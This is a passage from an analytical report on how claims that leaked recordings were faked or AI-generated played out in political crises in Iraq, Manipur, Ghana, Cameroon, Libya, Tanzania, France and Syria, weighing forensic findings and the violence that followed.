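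The comparison with the interview is the most useful of these arguments because it is evidence against a human impersonator as well as against AI. The background noise is weaker evidence than the group thought, because an editor can add the kind of sounds that the group said could not be fabricated. The lack of Arabic voice-cloning tools was a fair argument in July 2022, but it no longer held by 2023, when cloned recordings of Omar al-Bashir appeared. Because the analysis covered only extracts that Fadhil had selected, it could not show what he had left out.

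The recordings are still probably genuine. Maliki's own allies treated them as a serious liability, and he may since have come close to admitting they are real. In *All of Iraq is listening*, an article for the Iraqi outlet Jummar, Hussein (2025) describes Maliki smiling as he answered a question about newer leaks in November 2024, and takes the answer as an indirect acknowledgement. Maliki joked that his opponents had celebrated the leaks about him and then found themselves the subject of others. The answer as quoted is too roundabout to be strong evidence.

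### What set off the Baghdad fighting

Heavy fighting broke out in Baghdad on 29 August 2022, 47 days after Fadhil released his first extract. According to accounts of that day, something other than the disputed recording triggered the fighting.

That morning Grand Ayatollah Kadhim al-Haeri, an Iran-based cleric who had been the Sadrists' religious guide since the murder of Sadr's father in 1999, resigned. He accused Sadr of dividing the Shia and told his followers to take guidance from Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Sadr answered by announcing his permanent retirement from politics. Hage Ali (2022), in *Muqtada al-Sadr Has Announced His Withdrawal From Politics*, says the announcement prompted Sadr's loyalists to clash with rival groups and storm a government complex.

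al-Salhy, in *Fear, a fatwa, and bloodshed*, reconstructs the next hours from interviews with protesters and commanders. Sadr's supporters had been camping outside parliament for almost five weeks. They took his words that everyone was "free from me" as permission to move, and occupied the Republican Palace. At 2.45 p.m. several hundred of them reached a bridge leading to a rival camp, where masked men opened fire. Sadr's armed wing arrived in the evening and fought for nearly 20 hours. The shooting stopped seven minutes after Sadr ordered a withdrawal the next day.

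ReliefWeb's *ISHM* (2022) reports at least 30 dead and nearly 400 wounded in Baghdad. Three commanders of Sadr's armed wing told al-Salhy that the wing alone had lost at least 49 fighters. Rudaw also traces the battle to Haeri's letter and Sadr's retirement. Hage Ali, al-Salhy and Rudaw do not mention the recordings in their accounts.

The dispute about authenticity that day concerned Haeri's letter. A protester named Jaafar told al-Salhy that he had asked friends whether it could be genuine, and Sadr suggested that Haeri had not written it of his own free will. Sadr's suspicion that Iran had dictated the letter made it more provocative, and he retired without waiting for anyone to investigate.

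The Maliki recordings may have contributed at an earlier stage. The Soufan Center's *IntelBrief* (2022) says they undermined his return as prime minister, and Al-Khafaji repeats reports that most of the Framework's members had pressed him to stand aside. The Framework nominated his ally Mohammed Shia al-Sudani instead. Sadr's followers stormed parliament twice in late July to block the Framework's plans. WHYY's *Iraqi protesters storm parliament in Baghdad, set up sit-in* describes the start of the camp from which they marched on 29 August.

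This causal chain is real but weak. Without the leak, the Framework might well have nominated Maliki, which would have angered the Sadrists at least as much. The contest over who would govern Iraq predated the recordings, and the protesters at the sit-in demanded new elections. Doubt about whether the voice was Maliki's played no part in the chain, since the recordings could damage his candidacy only to the extent that people thought he had said those things.

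### An inquiry without a known ruling

The court inquiry produced no known ruling on the recordings. Rudaw reported that in July the Supreme Judicial Council passed a request for legal measures to an investigative court in Baghdad and said investigators were examining whether the recordings were authentic. In September the head of the Sadrist bloc asked for an arrest warrant and a travel ban. Maliki appeared before a judge on 11 October 2022, repeated that the audio was fake and left on bail. Hussein wrote in January 2025 that the appearance lasted a few minutes and that Maliki had faced no repercussions.

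The leaked recordings did not end Maliki's career. ReliefWeb's *Iraq Security and Humanitarian Monitor, Monitoring the Crisis (ISHM)* (2026) records that the Coordination Framework nominated him for prime minister on 24 January 2026, although at least four senior figures withheld their support. President Trump warned Iraqi politicians against another Maliki government. Daily Sabah's *Iraq’s ruling bloc nominates Ali al-Zaidi for PM after Maliki withdrawal* reports that Maliki withdrew in April and the Framework chose the businessman Ali al-Zaidi.

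Maliki's denial, like Mubarak Ardol's in Sudan a year later, may have given his allies an excuse to wait until the scandal passed. But powerful Iraqis rarely face consequences after a leak, so the denial may have made no difference. Hussein reviews more than a decade of leaked political recordings, which usually led to outrage, sometimes an announced investigation, and then silence. In October 2019 a court ordered the arrest of a former provincial council leader over a recording in which he seemed to tell security forces to use excessive force against protesters. He called the recording fabricated, and no further investigation came to light.

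In July 2019 Kata'ib Hezbollah, a militia within Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces, released a recording in which an American intelligence agent supposedly asked an Iraqi general for the locations of the militia's forces. A defence ministry investigation cleared the general the next month, and Kata'ib Hezbollah responded by accusing the American embassy of protecting him. The official finding came within weeks, but the dispute continued because the militia did not trust the state that issued it.

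Hussein's list includes leaks from 2012, 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2024, several of them disputed, and he does not link any of them to armed clashes. The list is a useful check on the Maliki case because he did not compile it to illustrate instability. Iraq has had many contested recordings and several outbreaks of fighting, so a few recordings will surface close to fighting by chance.

### The Manipur tapes

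Manipur, in north-east India, has been a conflict zone since May 2023, when violence began between the Meitei majority and the Kuki-Zo tribes. Newsreel Asia's *From the Editor's Desk* (2026) reports that more than 250 people have died and tens of thousands have been displaced, and that Kuki-Zo areas were still cut off from Meitei ones in January 2026. India is not a fragile state, and its Supreme Court can require a government to answer for its actions, but the court's authority does not make local police or official laboratories credible to both communities in Manipur.

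The tapes leaked in August 2024. A whistleblower had supposedly recorded N. Biren Singh, Manipur's chief minister and a Meitei, speaking about the violence. According to The News Minute's *Manipur violence*, the speaker gives instructions to let Meitei groups seize state weapons and promises to prevent their arrest. ThePrint's *Leaked tapes of Manipur CM?* reports that the state government, which Singh headed, called the recordings doctored and said its police were investigating.

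The Kuki Organisation for Human Rights Trust asked the Supreme Court for an independent investigation and hired a private laboratory, Truth Labs, to examine the audio. The court then sought official reports. The table gives the results that have become public.

| Date | Laboratory | Material | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Truth Labs | Audio supplied by the Kuki group | Continuous recording; 93% probability that the speaker is Singh |
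| April 2025 | Central Forensic Science Laboratory | Leaked audio | Inconclusive |
| October 2025 | National Forensic Sciences University | Leaked clips | Edited and tampered with; unfit for voice comparison |
| Early 2026 | National Forensic Sciences University | 48-minute clip | Edited part of a longer recording; authenticity and speaker not established |
| July 2026 | National Forensic Sciences University | Recording of 2 hours 26 minutes | Manipulated |

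The account of the first report draws on Newsreel Asia's *Analysis of Independent Forensic Report on 'Manipur Tapes'* (2025) and on the Indian news site The Wire, which saw the document. The Pioneer's *Will file CFSL report on authenticity of Biren tape shortly* (2025) gives the date of the second report, which the government filed under seal. Outlook India's *Supreme Court* describes the earlier official findings as inconclusive. The third report, from the university, used the words "modified, edited and tampered", which became public when a judge read them out on 3 November 2025, according to EastMojo (2025).

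### Why the laboratories seem to disagree

Truth Labs called the recording continuous and the university called it edited, but they may not have examined the same material. The Tribune reported that in December 2025 the judges asked why the government had not sent all the available audio for testing. In *Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India & Anr* (2026), an order dated 7 January 2026, the Supreme Court of India sent the full 48 minutes for testing. It asked whether anyone had modified, edited or tampered with the clips, and whether the voice matched the one in recordings Singh accepted as his own.

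Whether the recording was edited and whether the voice is Singh's are separate questions, because an edited recording can contain a genuine voice. A person who cuts 48 minutes out of a conversation of nearly two and a half hours, perhaps to protect a source, has edited it without changing a word the speaker said. An editor can also join genuine phrases to give them a new meaning. Such a splice would pass a voice comparison, so even a perfect match could not prove that Singh made the alleged admissions.

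If Truth Labs began by assuming that Singh was as likely as not to be the speaker, its 93% figure means that the audio evidence favours his being the speaker by about 13 to 1. A judge who began with a 20% suspicion should then arrive at about 77%. That is a serious indication, but well short of the certainty that a criminal court would want, and one party had hired the laboratory.

The official laboratories have a similar problem. They belong to the central government, which is a litigant in the case and was led by the same political party as Manipur under Singh. This does not show that their findings are wrong, and the Kuki group itself confirmed one of them by producing the longer recording from which the 48 minutes came. But "unfit for voice comparison" describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that Singh was not the speaker.

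### The Supreme Court's position

The judges have lost patience with the laboratories more than once. Ritu Yadav reports for the legal news site Bar and Bench that, at one hearing, the judges learned that the university could not reach a conclusion on the 48-minute clip and asked whether the whistleblower would hand over the uncut version. The Wire reports that the court criticised the delays and the lack of clear findings, suggested that Singh give a fresh voice sample in person, and refused to close the case. The court also questioned how much secretly recorded and edited audio could prove.

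On 30 April 2026 the court ordered the university to test the complete recording, according to The Hitavada's *SC orders forensic test of audio clip linking ex-CM to Manipur violence* (2026). The university's six-page report is dated 30 July. In early August, according to NDTV's *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated*, the government's lawyer said that the longer recording had also been altered, citing a scientist at the central laboratory who counted 41 alterations, and asked the court to dismiss the petition with costs. The Kuki group's lawyer again pointed to the voice match.

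The court gave both sides the report, as Bakshi (2026) also records in *Biren Singh Audio Clips Manipulated*, and adjourned so that they could respond. It has not ruled on whether the tapes are genuine or fake. The count of 41 alterations does not help much until someone explains whether they are pauses, gaps or joins that change the meaning.

### Whether doubt did harm in Manipur

The violence began 15 months before the tapes leaked, so they cannot have started it. It is unclear whether they contributed to Singh's resignation. He stepped down on 9 February 2025, six days after the Supreme Court asked for the first official report on them, and the central government then imposed direct rule. The hearing may have added to the pressure on him, but he also faced a revolt within his own party and a possible vote of no confidence. If the tapes did contribute, the claim that they were doctored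 did not keep him in office, even though no official examiner had contradicted it.

Doubt about the recordings probably caused harm more slowly. Singh is accused of letting one side in an ethnic conflict arm itself while he was head of government, and more than two years after the leak no court had decided whether to order the investigation that the Kuki group wants. Each new laboratory report gave one community a reason to feel vindicated and the other a reason to suspect the examiner. That deepens distrust, although nobody has measured by how much, and many Kukis already regarded Singh as partisan.

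Other institutions did not fill the gap. In December 2026 Justice Ujjal Bhuyan of the Supreme Court said that India's National Human Rights Commission could have begun an inquiry into the Manipur violence on its own initiative, as reported in Hindustan Times' *SC judge Justice Ujjal Bhuyan questions NHRC’s inaction during Manipur violence* (2026). An independent inquiry could have questioned witnesses and traced the looted weapons, and that evidence would bear on what Singh did even if the audio never became fit for comparison.

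### Malaysia's minister and the wrong-person defence

In June 2019 a clip showing two men in bed circulated among Malaysian politicians and journalists. A ministerial aide, Haziq Abdullah Abdul Aziz, said that he was one of the men and that the other was Azmin Ali, the economic affairs minister. Azmin denied it and called the video a plot to destroy his career. The police later said that experts had found the video authentic but that facial recognition could not identify the men. The findings did not settle whether Azmin was in the video, which was the politically important question.

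The governing coalition, Pakatan Harapan, collapsed in February 2020, when Azmin led a group of legislators out of his party and the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, resigned. The main quarrel was over whether and when Mahathir would hand power to Anwar Ibrahim, who led Azmin's party and was Azmin's rival within it. That quarrel predated the video, which writers on deepfakes sometimes connect to the collapse.

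The video worsened relations between the two camps mainly because Azmin's supporters suspected that people close to Anwar had spread it, and less because people were unsure what it showed. A politician who is certain that colleagues are trying to ruin him has a reason to leave them, whether the recording is real or forged. This kind of harm depends on who people think released the recording, so neither the ambiguity explanation nor the forgery explanation covers it.

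### A confession in Myanmar

After Myanmar's generals seized power on 1 February 2021, military television broadcast a confession by Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of Yangon. He said he had given large sums of money and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the ousted civilian leader. Many viewers thought his voice and lip movements seemed artificial, and shared results from online detectors that wrongly flagged the video as fake.

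Specialists thought the video more likely showed a real man speaking under pressure. The viewers were therefore right to distrust the confession, but probably for the wrong reason. Their mistake was risky because if an authority proves that a recording was not made with AI, people may assume that the confession is true. A prisoner's statement also needs to be tested for coercion, which AI detectors cannot do.

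The case fits the existing-crisis explanation best. Doubt about the video did not cause the coup or protect Suu Kyi, whom a military-controlled court sentenced in April 2022 to five years in prison for accepting the money and gold. Even if everyone had accepted the video as authentic, the army's opponents would still have had good reason to reject the claims made in it, and the military would still have controlled the court.

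### Honduras Gate

The most recent of these disputes has produced no finding on whether the recordings are real. In late April 2026, two outlets founded by the Spanish left-wing politician Pablo Iglesias and a website called Hondurasgate.ch published 37 recordings of what they said were private conversations. According to MercoPress' *'Honduras Gate' audios linking Milei to a disinformation network stir controversy* (2026), a voice attributed to Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras, says that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is giving $350,000 to a news site that would prepare material against the governments of Mexico and Colombia and against the Zelaya family in Honduras.

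Hernández said that the voice was not his and that the recordings were false. By mid-June no one had independently confirmed them. Iglesias himself openly acknowledged the problem with leaked calls, telling an Argentine newspaper that "the only evidence is what is said in the audio". A bank transfer or the site's registration would be stronger evidence than another voice test.

By June the recordings had caused a regional controversy, and some of those named had issued denials while others stayed silent. MercoPress does not report unrest. The recordings could still damage relations between governments if officials believe them, but uncertainty about whether they are real seems to have limited their effect so far, since a government that retaliated on this evidence would look reckless.

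### A dispute that Ghana settled

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's vice-presidential candidate, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their confiscated excavators. The promise was highly controversial because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers. His campaign quickly said the footage was doctored. Agunwa and Cobbinah, who work for WITNESS and a Ghanaian media group, explain how journalists responded.

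A sign language interpreter had stood beside the candidate, so the broadcaster GHOne first asked two other interpreters what the signs meant, but their answers differed. The journalists then compared several versions of the speech that people had filmed from different angles, and the words were the same in all of them. The campaign still insisted that the recording had been manipulated, and the newsrooms lacked forensic tools, so the journalists turned to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force.

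Four teams of experts examined the footage and none found evidence of AI manipulation. Two ran detection tools, but the teams relied mainly on the crowd, the interpreter and the match between the camera angles. They also argued that AI could not yet produce a full-body deepfake synchronised across several views. That argument weakens as generators improve, as does Tech 4 Peace's point about Arabic voices. Footage from several independent witnesses is still valuable, because a forger would need to control all their accounts or persuade them to lie.

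The candidate's camp did not reply to the findings. Its silence was not an admission, but it ended the public argument about the video. The election went ahead in December, and the ruling party lost and conceded. Nothing suggests that the brief doubt about whether the video was real threatened the state, and the defeat had too many other possible causes for anyone to attribute it to the video.

Ghana also had journalists who could publish the experts' findings and a campaign that stood to lose votes by repeating a discredited claim, and these mattered as much as the examination. In Iraq, by contrast, Maliki did not change his story and the courts moved no faster after a public finding that the recordings of him were genuine. Ghana's journalists also had an easier task, because their recording showed a public speech rather than a private meeting.

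## Case reports: states that dismissed footage of killings and captivity as fake

A state that wants to discredit a recording commands the soldiers in the footage, decides whether to prosecute them and can sometimes shut down the internet. A politician caught on a leaked tape may lack these powers. Authorities in Cameroon, eastern Libya and Tanzania all disputed footage of serious abuses and stayed in power. The coordination models imply that doubt about evidence of a ruler's crimes should protect the ruler, but in practice this effect is hard to separate from the protection that force provides.

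### The killings near Zelevet

In July 2018 a video spread on social media showing Cameroonian soldiers leading away two women and two young children at gunpoint. BBC News' *Cameroon* describes the soldiers blindfolding them, forcing them to the ground and shooting them 22 times. The soldiers accuse the women of involvement with Boko Haram, the Islamist armed group the army was fighting in the Far North region. The government's spokesman, Issa Tchiroma Bakary, called the video "fake news" and, as The Intercept (2018) reported, "an unfortunate attempt to distort actual facts and intoxicate the public".

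His flat denial was hard to disprove at first, even without any mention of AI, because the public did not yet know where or when the shooting had taken place, and anyone can put on a uniform. Amnesty International's *Cameroon*, a statement from the same month, drew on the weapons, uniforms and speech in the video and on testimony from the area. It concluded that the evidence strongly suggested the killers were Cameroonian soldiers.

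BBC Africa Eye, the broadcaster's investigative unit for Africa, worked with Amnesty and volunteer investigators to establish where and when the killings took place. They matched the mountain ridge in the background to the terrain near the town of Zelevet, and compared buildings and paths in the video with satellite images. They then narrowed the date by using the length and direction of a soldier's shadow to work out the sun's position, which at a known location fits only certain dates. The sun follows almost the same course in late March as in mid-September, so they used a footpath that appears only in the dry months to tell the two periods apart. According to The Intercept, they placed the killings between 20 March and 5 April 2015, three years before the video surfaced.

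One soldier carried a Zastava M21, a Serbian-made rifle rare in the region but used by parts of Cameroon's army. The investigators also named some of the alleged killers. A forger could obtain the right uniforms or rifle, but it is much harder to explain how one could have filmed identifiable soldiers on a particular hillside in the spring of 2015.

The government had already announced an investigation when Amnesty published its statement in July, before this reconstruction appeared in September. The Daily Beast reports that President Paul Biya ordered the investigation after an international outcry, and that an army officer said four suspects were under arrest. The authorities later announced that they had arrested all seven soldiers in the video, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Cameroon troops jailed 10 years for murder of four civilians*. The reconstruction therefore did not cause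 the government's first reversal, but it made a return to the denial very difficult.

A military court convicted five of the seven in August 2020 after a closed-door trial (Human Rights Watch, 2020). A captain and three soldiers each received ten years in prison. StopBlaBlaCam's *Zeleved summary execution* (2020) reports that the private who filmed the killings received two years. The trial would probably not have happened without his video.

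The Intercept (2020) noted after the verdict that Cameroon had still not acted in many other atrocity cases. It did act, though slowly, over the village of Ngarbuh, where government troops and allied militiamen killed at least 21 civilians, 13 of them children, in February 2020. Although one of its false denials had been exposed in 2018, the government again rejected the accusations at first, then admitted in April 2020 that soldiers were involved. Africanews (2026) reports that a military court jailed three soldiers in February 2026.

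### Libya's missing member of parliament

Ibrahim al-Dressi represented Benghazi in Libya's House of Representatives. According to Menas Associates' *Video of missing Libyan MP sparks conflicting outrage* (2025), he publicly criticised the authorities in eastern Libya a week before he disappeared. Unidentified gunmen abducted him on 16 May 2024, after he left an event celebrating a military campaign by Khalifa Haftar, whose Libyan Arab Armed Forces control the east. Almost a year later, photos and a video appeared of a half-naked man who looks like al-Dressi, chained by the neck in what seems to be a cell. In the video, the man pleads his innocence.

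Haftar's side gave more than one explanation. The Internal Security Agency in Benghazi, an armed group under the LAAF, called the video a deepfake. News Central's *Tripoli Condemns ‘Degrading’ Images of Kidnapped Libyan MP* reports that a television channel friendly to Haftar quoted members of parliament who called the images fabricated, possibly with AI. The eastern interior ministry said that "unidentified criminals affiliated with a gang" had kidnapped the MP, according to African Insider, which would clear the LAAF even if the video were real. The LAAF's supporters could therefore use whichever explanation their audience found easier to believe.

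Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2025) describes the only expert examination with published results. Five teams examined the video through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, and four found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. The fifth noticed inconsistent lighting in the shadows but warned that the file's poor quality could have caused a false positive. These findings are moderately good evidence that the video is real, but all five teams worked from a poor-quality file and may have made the same mistakes. Human Rights Watch says it could not verify the images. A forger would also run less risk of exposure by faking a video of a missing man, because he cannot come forward to deny it.

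The United Nations mission in Libya, UNSMIL, asked UN forensic experts to assess the video and, in the same statement, called for an independent investigation of the disappearance. The investigation mattered more, because al-Dressi was missing whether or not the video was real. If the security agency was right that the video was forged, finding him unharmed would have proved it, but by September 2025 nobody had seen or heard from him.

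That month the LAAF told Human Rights Watch that, as a military institution, it did not carry out forensic investigations such as authenticating videos. An agency under its command had already publicly ruled on the video's authenticity. Libya's public prosecutor had opened an investigation shortly after the video appeared (Amnesty International, 2025), but had published no findings and did not reply to Human Rights Watch. The rival government in Tripoli demanded an international inquiry (TRT Afrika, 2025), but because it is Haftar's enemy, his supporters could easily dismiss its outrage.

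The claim of forgery may have been most useful among Haftar's own allies. Menas Associates notes that al-Dressi belongs to the Dersa tribe, which has supported the LAAF since its foundation. A tribal leader who accepted that Haftar's men had done what the video showed would have to break with Haftar or visibly tolerate it, and doubt about the video let him put off that choice. This is an inference from the leaders' position, since none of them is on record saying so.

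### Tanzania's dispute over the scale of the killing

Tanzanian officials mostly tried to stop people from sharing the footage rather than claim it was forged. Protests began on election day, 29 October 2025, over the exclusion of President Samia Suluhu Hassan's main challengers, and the government cut off the internet for five days. Hassan, whom the electoral commission credited with 98% of the vote, soon acknowledged that people had died, but her government called the opposition's count of hundreds of deaths a huge exaggeration. When the internet returned, police warned people not to share images that might "cause panic", according to Citizen Digital's *Tanzanian police warn against sharing images following deadly election protests*. The authorities also vowed to arrest Mange Kimambi, an activist in the United States who was posting pictures of the dead. These threats suggest that officials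 expected viewers to believe the images.

In November, CNN's *Blood on streets* (2025) combined geolocated videos, acoustic analysis of gunshots and witness accounts, and found that police and armed men had shot at groups of protesters, many of whom appeared unarmed or held only rocks and sticks. Gerson Msigwa, the government's chief spokesman, called the investigation "slanderous" and part of an "information warfare" campaign, and complained that the reporter had worked from a distance with "phone-captured pictures". According to The Chanzo's *Tanzania Slams CNN ‘Slander’ as ‘Information Warfare’ Over Post-Election Violence Report* (2025), Msigwa attacked the reporter's methods and motives but did not allege that anyone had faked the videos. He also offered condolences to the bereaved and asked the media to let a government commission finish its work.

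Anonymous and partisan social media accounts were sometimes blunter than spokesmen. The fact-checking project Piga Firimbi counted up to 30 hashtags and keywords between 20 November and 5 December that blamed protesters for the violence and called reports of killings fake or foreign-funded. On 9 December, when activists had planned new protests, the police said that images of demonstrations were old or unrelated to that day. The police may have been right, since The Star (2025) reports that many people stayed indoors because they feared confrontations with the security forces.

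Later investigations supported CNN's main finding. Amnesty International's *Tanzania* (2025) documented security forces firing live ammunition at people who posed no imminent threat and taking bodies away. For *Tanzania* (2026), DW obtained a leaked police report that listed 68 dead civilians in the city of Mwanza. The Centre for Information Resilience (2026), a British organisation that investigates digital evidence, collected 185 items and verified the precise location of 44. The other 141 may also be genuine, but they show how much footage of a real event can remain open to denial even after specialists have examined it.

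Some of the images were fake. Fact-checkers at Africa Check found that someone had used AI to turn a Reuters photograph of a Tanzanian riot policeman into a fake video. After the CNN investigation, a manipulated video circulated in which Hassan seemed to praise CNN's correspondent.

The government's commission reported on 23 April 2026 that 518 people had died, most of them from gunshot wounds. This was the first official acknowledgement of the scale of the killing, according to Reuters' *Tanzania inquiry says over 500 killed in last year's election violence* (2026). The commission had received 450 still images and 880 video clips. A commissioner said in The Citizen's *Inquiry commission addresses Tanzania's election fatalities and viral images debate* that some were genuine, some came from places such as Kenya and Gaza, and in some, AI had enlarged crowds or changed the background.

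An official inquiry thus found both fakes and hundreds of deaths. But it also concluded that trained organisers had planned and financed the unrest. It could not substantiate reports of mass graves at Kondo, near Dar es Salaam, although CNN's satellite images had seemed to support them. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the full report is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check which clips the experts rejected, or why. The main opposition party called the report an attempt to whitewash the government's crimes.

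The United States said it was reconsidering its relations with Tanzania, according to OPB's *U.S. reconsiders Tanzania ties after deadly post-election crackdown* (2025). African election observers were also outspoken, but Chatham House's *Tanzania’s election violence* (2025) describes a fragmented international response and reports that the observers' statements had no consequences. A year after the election, the authorities had arrested nobody for the abuses, according to Human Rights Watch's *No Accountability One Year After Tanzania Election Violence* (2026). allAfrica's *Tanzanie* (2026) reports that the anniversary was marked with church services but no official ceremony, and that the American embassy paid tribute to the victims while the authorities warned against new protests.

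### Macron and the French riots

Leaders of countries with stronger institutions also cast doubt on images in general terms. On 17 October 2026, protests in France over the cost of living turned into rioting and looting. Four days later, President Emmanuel Macron told reporters in Qatar, "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France." *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, notes that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false. AFP (2026) took his remarks as veiled criticism of Donald Trump, who had blamed migrants for the violence, and Benjamin Netanyahu, who had blamed Islamic extremists.

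People independent of Macron had already identified some of the fakes. On 19 October the Greek news site Enikos (2026) listed several, including a protester dressed as the Pink Panther and an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped to their underwear. One post with a picture of the couple had over 3 million views by that day. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026), French fact-checkers at TF1 Info asked the Paris prosecutor's office about the alleged attack, and the office had no information to support the story. *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) reports that detection tools also identified the picture as synthetic.

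*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that officials who call something fake should name the clip, use a method that others can repeat and correct their mistakes. Macron named no clip, which was careless because a vague warning can also make people doubt genuine footage of the looting. French viewers could still find specific examples and the evidence against them. Tanzania's commission made a similar claim about AI images and was probably right about some of them, but Tanzanians had no comparable way to check.

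Macron also did not deny that the riots had happened. He rejected false scenes and, separately, the claim that migrants and Islamists were responsible. Proof that the picture of the couple is synthetic supports only the first rejection, because it doesn't show who took part in the real looting.

### Delay, excuses and force

There is little evidence that the denials persuaded many people, though persuasion is harder to measure than delay. The hashtags in Tanzania show that somebody tried to persuade readers, but the number of hashtags does not measure how many readers believed them.

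| Event | First official response | Later official action | Time between event and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelevet video, July 2018 | "Fake news" | Five convictions in August 2020 | About two years |
| Ngarbuh killings, February 2020 | Rejected the accusations | Soldiers' involvement admitted in April 2020, three soldiers jailed in February 2026 | Two months to the admission, six years to the sentences |
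| al-Dressi video, May 2025 | "Deepfake", or the work of a gang | Investigation with no published findings by September 2025 | Over four months without findings |
| Tanzanian killings, from 29 October 2025 | Admitted deaths, disputed the number | Official count in April 2026, no arrests by October | Six months to the count, a year without arrests |

Doubt about recordings explains only a small part of these delays. In Cameroon, the government stopped calling the video fake within weeks, and the investigation and trial took up the rest of the two years. In Libya, al-Dressi had been missing for almost a year before any video appeared, and the prosecutor became more active once it did. Tanzania's government delayed mainly by asking everyone to wait for a commission it had appointed, which it could have done without questioning any images.

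The denials may have been more useful as excuses for inaction. Members of Libya's parliament who called the images fabricated did not have to demand that their own side release a colleague. Chatham House notes that no official of Tanzania's ruling party criticised the violence. Msigwa's talk of information warfare gave party members a patriotic reason to stay silent, but fear or ambition could also have kept them quiet.

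Force explains why these governments survived better than denial does. Tanzanians stayed at home on 9 December because they feared the security forces, and there is no sign that they doubted the videos of the October killings. Haftar's forces controlled Benghazi before and after the al-Dressi video. In Cameroon, the footage led to the arrest of a few soldiers but does not appear to have threatened Biya, so the denial cannot explain why he stayed in office.

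These denials damaged governments' credibility more clearly than they improved stability. In 2018 Amnesty cited Cameroon's hasty denial as a reason to doubt that the government's investigation would be genuine. In Tanzania, people who had watched the government minimise the deaths had little reason to trust its commission, even where independent fact-checkers agreed that fakes were circulating. A state that loses trust will find it harder to convince people later that a dangerous forgery is fake.

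These cases probably make denial look less effective than it is. They became well known partly because the footage was good enough, or the victim prominent enough, for outsiders to investigate. If a government dismisses a blurred clip of killings in a remote village and nobody can work out where it was filmed, the denial may succeed completely and the case may never be reported.

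## Case reports: false recordings that were believed and led to violence

One of the deadliest episodes to follow a disputed recording began in April 2025, when Syrian social media users shared a false audio clip that insulted the Prophet Muhammad and attributed it to Marwan Kiwan, a cleric from the Druze religious minority. Kiwan denied that the voice was his, apparently hours before gunmen attacked a mostly Druze town near Damascus. More than 100 people died within a week.

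Of these cases, this one best supports the forgery explanation. Many of the attackers probably believed the recording, but it is harder to show, here and in the other cases, that this belief led them to attack.

### The attack on Jaramana

Jaramana, a town on the edge of Damascus, was already tense before the clip appeared. Islamist-led rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and their new government was trying to bring Druze militias under its control. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that fighting broke out there in late February 2025 after someone killed a government security officer at a checkpoint.

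The clip began to circulate late on Sunday 27 April, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fake Audio Sparks Deadly Sectarian Clashes Near Damascus* (2025). That day, students in Homs attacked Druze classmates in their dormitories, according to Syrians for Truth and Justice's *‘You’re a Druze… We Will Burn You and Your Motorcycle’* (2025). Kiwan posted a video on Monday. *At least 10 killed in Syria after clashes sparked by audio clip* (Sanadiki, 2025) quotes him as saying "I categorically deny that the audio was made by me". Rudaw reports that he also asked listeners to compare his voice with the recording.

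Gunmen reached Jaramana that night, many of them from the neighbouring, mainly Sunni town of Mleiha. New Lines' *Syria's Druze Are Wary in the Wake of Attacks* describes them arguing about the clip with Druze guards at a checkpoint before the fighting started. *International Human Rights Law and International Humanitarian Law violations*, by the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on the Syrian Arab Republic, gives a different account, in which a Druze member of the government's security forces noticed non-Druze colleagues waving armed men on motorbikes through the checkpoint. When the men learned that he was Druze, they opened fire, wounding him and killing two other Druze officers and a civilian.

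On 29 April, after the attack had begun, Syria's Interior Ministry said its preliminary findings "do not conclusively link" Kiwan to the recording. In the same statement, it thanked citizens for their religious zeal in defending the Prophet's honour, which Syrians for Truth and Justice call an implicit endorsement of the violent reaction.

Negotiators calmed Jaramana that day with a new security arrangement, but fighting had already begun in Ashrafiyat Sahnaya, about 13 kilometres away. A truce there collapsed in the evening as tribal fighters and other armed groups arrived. On 30 April attackers ambushed a convoy of men travelling from Suwayda, the main Druze province, to help defend the town. Up to 48 people died in the ambush and the clashes that followed. Israel, which says it protects the Druze, bombed targets near Damascus. The fighting subsided after local leaders and the government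 reached agreements on 30 April and 1 May.

The reported death toll rose quickly, partly because later counts covered more places.

| Date | Reported deaths | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 10 to 13 | Jaramana |
| 1 May | 56 | Jaramana and Sahnaya |
| 3 May | More than 80 | Several Druze-majority areas |
| 3 May | 119 | Three districts near Damascus |
| 8 May | 134 | 88 Druze fighters, 14 civilians, 32 members of government and allied forces |

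The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a war monitor, gave the figure of 56, quoted in the Associated Press's *Syrian Druze spiritual leader slams government over deadly sectarian clashes*. Local authorities gave the figure above 80, reported in DW's *Latest deadly violence in Syria* (2025). The Observatory also counted 119, and Syrians for Truth and Justice identified 99 of the dead. EUAA cites the highest figure. According to the breakdowns, most of the dead were armed, so this was a battle as well as a massacre, but gunmen also murdered unarmed people in their homes and on the street.

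### Whose voice it was

No published finding shows that AI produced the recording. Druze leaders in Jaramana called it "fabricated", which could mean a cloned voice, an impersonator or a false attribution. The ministry was cautious in its wording and did not name another speaker. A digital media expert said in The Media Line's *Syria Probes Viral Blasphemous Audio as Sectarian Unrest Turns Deadly* that anonymous accounts make such material hard to trace.

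Ten months later, in February 2026, an activist who is not Druze claimed on social media that he had created the recording and that others had spread it after he deleted it from his accounts. The Commission of Inquiry kept a copy of the post and states that the attribution to a Druze cleric was wrong, but it does not explain how the activist made the recording. He may have spoken the insults himself. Unlike the cloned audio of Sudan's army commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, this clip did not require machine learning.

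If a man did speak the words, the relevant test was the voice comparison that Kiwan proposed. An AI detector would have found no synthetic speech, which would have made the clip look authentic. The clip may have been false only in the name people attached to it, but such a cheapfake still counts as a case supporting the forgery explanation.

### Convinced attackers and convenient pretexts

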